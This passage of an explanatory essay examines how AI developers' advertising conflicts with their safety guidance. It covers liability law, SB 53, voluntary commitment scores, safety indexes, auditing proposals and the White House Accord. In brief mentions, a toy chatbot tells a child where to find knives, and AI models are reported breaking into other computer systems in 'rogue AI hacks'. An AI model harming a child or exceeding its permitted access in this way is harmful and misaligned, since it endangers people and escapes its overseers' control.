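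Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. If an agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could have a claim. A company could not claim if its agent leaked its budget, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover leaks of business data.

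Wrong advice is a harder case. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed it had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. But a chatbot is software, so courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer is just information or a defect in the product.

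### False statements under SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the only one of these laws written specifically for the safety statements of leading AI developers. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model (roughly, one trained with the most computing power). A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The law also prohibits "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about how a company is implementing its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

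The ban is narrow. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. A talking toy bear that tells a child where to find knives and a misleading example of what to do with budget files both fall well short of this definition.

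A developer would more clearly violate the law if it promised in its framework to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, skipped the test, and announced at launch that it had followed the framework. Even then, the company could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators added that exception late in the process and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The fine applies to each violation, and the Attorney General enforces the law, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. For a company with billions in revenue, the investigation and publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

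A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk. This is a real drawback, especially for interviews and blog posts. But the same law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and risk assessments, so they can't stay completely silent, and the good-faith exception protects honest, reasonable mistakes.

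The nearest thing to enforcement so far is California's formal investigation into a hack involving OpenAI's models, known as the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The next day he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). But SB 53 didn't cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), so any case over it would probably have to rely on other laws. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers that omission a mistake.

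New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

### Boasts, business customers and free code

American law generally tolerates puffery, which is advertising too vague to prove false, on the theory that buyers don't take it seriously. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. OpenAI's "built to handle everything" is probably puffery too. Tesla's "no action required" sentence was much riskier, because anyone could check it against the manual.

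Business customers get less protection than consumers. Courts expect them to read their contracts, which often cap the seller's liability and bar buyers from relying on anything the sales staff promised. The FTC judges advertising aimed at specialists by how specialists would understand it. Under the Texas consumer law used against Pieces, a business with assets of $25 million or more can't bring its own claim, so some hospitals might have depended on the Attorney General to act for them.

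Customers who sue for deception also usually have to prove that they saw the claim and that it affected their decision. That is why Tesla buyers in California lost the right to sue as a group in October 2026. A regulator normally has to show only that the claim was likely to mislead, so it is better placed to deal with a conflict between marketing and warnings that is spread across many posts and pages. The *Stevens* court let the jury infer that promotion had influenced the doctor, but it had evidence that salesmen had visited him and that he read journals containing the advertisements.

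Free sample code is the hardest case. Open-source licences, including the one Anthropic used for its example servers, typically provide the code "as is", without any warranty. A company that copies the code has accepted those terms and would struggle to recover its losses from the developer. The company's customers never accepted the licence, but American courts often reject negligence claims between parties who have no contract with each other when the only loss is money.

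The EU's directive doesn't fill this gap, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and its introductory text also excludes "mere source code". A company that builds free code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code, even if the code's author isn't. Someone could argue that Anthropic's servers were part of a commercial activity because they helped make Claude more useful to paying customers. If that argument failed, the company that copied the example would have to compensate an injured user and the developer that published it would owe nothing.

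## What the gaps say about voluntary commitments

Many of these gaps break no law, so the public depends heavily on promises that nobody can enforce. A single advertisement that contradicts a developer's own manual is weak evidence that the developer will break its other safety promises, because an honest but disorganized company can produce the same gap as a dishonest one. How the company responds when someone points out the gap is much better evidence.

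### Three ways a gap can arise

A company may want both messages because the advertisement wins customers and the warning gives its lawyers something to cite when a customer gets hurt. When NHTSA complained about Tesla's posts in 2024, Tesla cited its warnings, which looks somewhat like deliberate double messaging. However, a company that sincerely thought its warnings were sufficient might have given the same answer.

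Departments that don't coordinate can produce a gap without any such plan. In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them to. Following those rules closely would interfere with everyday work, so the organizations keep the rules separate from the work, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. At an AI developer, for example, the policy team might write a careful usage policy without anyone asking the sales team to read it.

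Decoupling is not quite an accident, because it gives the organization the respectability of having rules and the freedom to ignore them, without any individual having to lie. Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupled organizations to avoid inspection or turn it into a ceremony, since a close look would expose the difference between the rules and the work. This is a reason to be cautious about audits that developers arrange for themselves.

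In July 2018, two Amazon employees gave different thresholds for police. This looks more like poor coordination than a plan to mislead the public, because people with such a plan would probably have agreed on a number first.

Guidance can also go out of date, as part of OpenAI's page on prompt injection has. Microsoft said, with some justification, that Copilot's "entertainment purposes" clause was outdated too.

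Each explanation predicts somewhat different evidence:

| Evidence | Double messaging | Poor coordination | Out-of-date guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | Staff discuss the conflict and keep both versions | Neither team mentions the other's text | Staff know the page is old but nobody rewrites it |
| Version history | The company revises the warning and leaves the conflict in place | The two texts change at unrelated times | The warning is older than the feature it conflicts with |
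| Reply to a complaint | The company defends both texts | The company corrects one of them, perhaps slowly | The company updates the guidance and explains what changed |

Gaps nearly always make the product look better. This is weak evidence about anyone's intentions, because an advertisement that shows less than the manual allows doesn't count as a gap.

Internal messages would be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit. The public knows how Tesla made its 2016 video because an engineer had to testify, and knows what Parke, Davis told its salesmen because Phyllis Stevens's family sued. Out-of-date guidance is the easiest explanation for outsiders to check, because dated copies of the page may be enough. A company that calls a warning obsolete should be able to say what it changed in the product to make the warning unnecessary.

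A gap can start as an oversight and become deliberate. Once a company knows that two of its texts conflict and decides to keep both, it no longer matters much that the conflict arose because two departments didn't talk to each other.

### How much one gap should change anyone's mind

A single gap is only weak evidence that a developer is unreliable, meaning that it would break a safety commitment when keeping it became expensive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 200 developers, half of them unreliable, and that 60% of the unreliable ones and 40% of the reliable ones have a gap.

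That makes 60 unreliable and 40 reliable developers with gaps. Someone who started with no idea whether a particular developer was reliable, and then found a gap, should therefore move from 50% to 60% confidence that it is unreliable:

60 / (60 + 40) = 60%

Now suppose that auditors notify all 100 developers with gaps. Half of the unreliable ones leave the gap uncorrected, but only 10% of the reliable ones do. That is 30 unreliable developers and four reliable ones, so the figure rises to about 88%:

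30 / (30 + 4) ≈ 88%

How a developer responds to a notice about a gap is better evidence of its reliability than the gap itself. Unreliable developers are one and a half times as likely as reliable ones to have a gap, but five times as likely to ignore a notice about it.

The other 66 developers correct their gaps, and 30 of them (about 45%) are unreliable. A developer that fixed a gap therefore seems slightly more likely to be reliable than one that nobody has examined.

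The result depends on percentages that nobody knows. A large company publishes thousands of pages, so perhaps 95% of unreliable developers and 90% of reliable ones have at least one gap. Finding one would then raise the probability that a developer is unreliable from 50% to only about 51%. Similarly, if reliable developers ignored 30% of notices instead of 10%, the final probability in the original example would fall from 88% to about 71%.

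Still, there are good reasons to expect a real difference in responses. After a notice, the company can no longer say it didn't know. Correcting a web page takes little time or money, so a company that refuses has some other reason for leaving the page unchanged. To correct it, somebody has to read an outsider's complaint, decide it is right, and get another department to change something it would rather keep. A developer needs the same habits when an outside tester reports a dangerous ability in a model that is about to go on sale.

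Still, several things can make a response misleading:

- The notice may never reach anyone who can act on it. Anthropic later reversed its initial dismissal of Cyata's report on the Git server, so that looks more like careless sorting than a refusal.
- A fast response, like OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, may be a response to publicity. A private notice with a deadline is a better test of whether the company acts when no one is watching.
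- The company may have a good reason to disagree, as Amazon perhaps did about the sheriff's office.
- A company can close a gap by deleting the warning, as OpenAI did with its ban on military use. Deleting guidance should count as a correction only if the company explains why people no longer need it.

The calculation also treats reliability as a single trait, which it probably isn't. Anthropic left a known flaw in its example database server and contradicts itself about what Cowork may read, yet it gave up the Pentagon's business rather than drop two limits on military use. Its chief executive fought for those limits but probably doesn't review product pages. A gap on a product page is therefore better evidence about the company's other product pages than about a promise its leaders care about.

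### What the White House scores measure

A more direct approach is to look for evidence that each company kept each commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) does this for the eight White House commitments. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators, one of which is whether the company takes steps to protect children. Each of the 16 companies got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

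The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals these files can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Palantir, scored zero. Some of those companies mostly don't develop models, so the commitment was never well suited to them.

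These scores measure public disclosure, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found the company had broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights, so the 17% may reflect secrecy as much as poor security.

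The scoring can also be too generous to companies, which matters more when looking for gaps between their guidance and their conduct. A company earns a point for publishing the inappropriate uses of its models, and keeps the point even if it advertises one of those uses. The researchers also excluded press reports and outside analysis, partly to be fair to the companies, so tests like PIRG's on talking toys could not have lowered any company's score.

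The July 2023 commitments were narrow. They applied only to generative models more powerful than any then released, so Amazon could sign without promising anything about Rekognition, which isn't generative. None of the eight covers what a company's partners advertise.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. They also want commitments tailored to each company's role, because some signatories build models while others mainly sell products based on them. Role-specific commitments would be a natural way to cover partners.

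### The 2026 AI Safety Index

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies on expert judgement as well as yes-or-no questions. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, published the index in July, with grades for nine companies from a panel of experts. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek warns that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

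The industry is evidently better at publishing safety documents than at convincing experts that it is ready for the largest risks. In information sharing, the companies' best category, the highest grade was a B+ and no company failed. In "existential safety", which concerns AI that could threaten humanity as a whole, the highest grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies got an F.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development in some circumstances, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An audit of gaps between companies' current guidance and their conduct would miss this, because a company that rewrites a promise before breaking it is still following its current guidance.

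Such a company may say that the old promise was out of date. Anthropic, for example, describes the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main voluntary safety policy, as reflecting its "current understanding of AI". That may well be true, but the company should have to support it as it would for an old warning, by explaining what it has learned that makes the earlier promise unnecessary. (Anthropic keeps a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations, so it can revise the voluntary one more freely.)

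### Whether counting gaps punishes openness

A developer that publishes more safety guidance has more guidance to contradict. Anthropic and OpenAI got the two highest grades in the 2026 index, and they appear in five of the seven cases described so far. If critics just count gaps, the easiest way for a company to improve its score is to publish less, which would leave its users worse off.

Using a rate instead of a count helps less than one might expect. Take two invented companies that each advertise 50 uses risky enough to need specific guidance:

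| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised uses with specific guidance | 40 | 5 |
| Uses where the advertising contradicts the guidance | 8 | 1 |
| Contradictions as a share of uses with guidance | 20% | 20% |
| Uses with guidance that the advertising follows | 32 of 50 (64%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

Counting contradictions makes Company A look eight times worse than Company B. The contradiction rate makes the two companies look equal, although Company B gives its customers no advice on 45 risky uses. The last row is the fairest comparison because missing advice also counts as a failure there.

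To calculate that row, auditors need to list the uses that require guidance, and they should apply the same list to every company. It could include health, money, children and agents that work unattended. Auditors should count only guidance specific enough to follow. They should also record any warning that a company removes without explanation, so that a company can't improve its score by deleting guidance.

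Disclosure studies like the one by Wang and colleagues have the opposite bias, because they raise a company's score for each document it publishes without checking whether its advertising is consistent with those documents. Publishing a disclosure score alongside a gap rate would make both harder to misuse. A company with a high disclosure score and many gaps may be open but badly coordinated, or its formal policies may be decoupled from its practice, as Meyer and Rowan described.

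The objection is sound for comparisons between companies, but it is a poor defence of a particular contradiction, because a customer who follows the advertisement doesn't benefit from the company's help page, however good it is. A company can also remove the contradiction without withdrawing its guidance, by changing the advertisement.

### Frontier AI auditing

Outsiders can find gaps in public material, but they usually can't tell why the gaps exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that could uncover the reasons. Independent experts would verify a leading developer's safety and security claims using non-public information, including governance records and staff interviews. An auditor with that access could ask who approved an advertisement and whether they had read the developer's safety guidance.

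The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, or how much confidence readers can place in an audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues set as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the methods to reach either of the top two levels.

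To limit conflicts of interest, auditors under the proposal would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor, and another body would audit the auditors. An audit's conclusions would expire when the product changed enough to undermine them. That would be useful for agents like Cowork, whose help page changed in important ways within about a month.

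Brundage and colleagues mention neither marketing nor partners' sales material in their executive summary. A claim like Anthropic's "Deleting anything needs your approval" would plausibly count as a safety claim for an auditor to verify. A customer story is harder to include, because it usually just shows someone using the product and makes no claim about safety. Auditors could still cover it when they compare the company's practice with its own policies, if they count advertising as part of that practice. They should, because advertising influences how customers use the product.

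A company's own auditors could check its marketing sooner and more cheaply. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that auditors examine models, the systems around them, and governance. Its examples include dangerous capabilities, access controls and the decision to release a model, but not advertisements. Anthropic's list of its risk assessments has a similar emphasis. The nine items range from attacks by test teams to an international management standard, and none compares marketing with safety guidance.

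### The White House Accord

The latest voluntary commitments, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, require outside auditors, at least on paper. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino.

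The accord has four layers. The companies agree to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as intended). An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses it, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The monitoring covers areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. It also covers models breaking into other computer systems, a problem that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported in the preceding months.

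The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

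The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits, and one might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but the definitions are missing. Without them, the accord allows the ceremonial inspection that Meyer and Rowan described.

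None of the four layers mentions marketing or partners. An auditor could confirm that a developer's controls against biological weapons work without ever seeing its product pages, its sample code or a toymaker's website. These priorities are defensible, because a biological weapon could kill far more people than a misleading advertisement. Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla, all behind cases described here, didn't sign the accord, although Musk signed for another of his companies.

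The signatories have agreed to keep meeting to develop standards and best practices, so they could still add marketing and partners to those standards. The internal team could review launch material against the usage policy before publication, and developers could require partners to do the same. The companies could also log every outside report of a gap, with the date it arrived and what they did about it, and show the log to their auditors. The log would take little work to keep and would replace the invented percentages for ignored notices with real ones.
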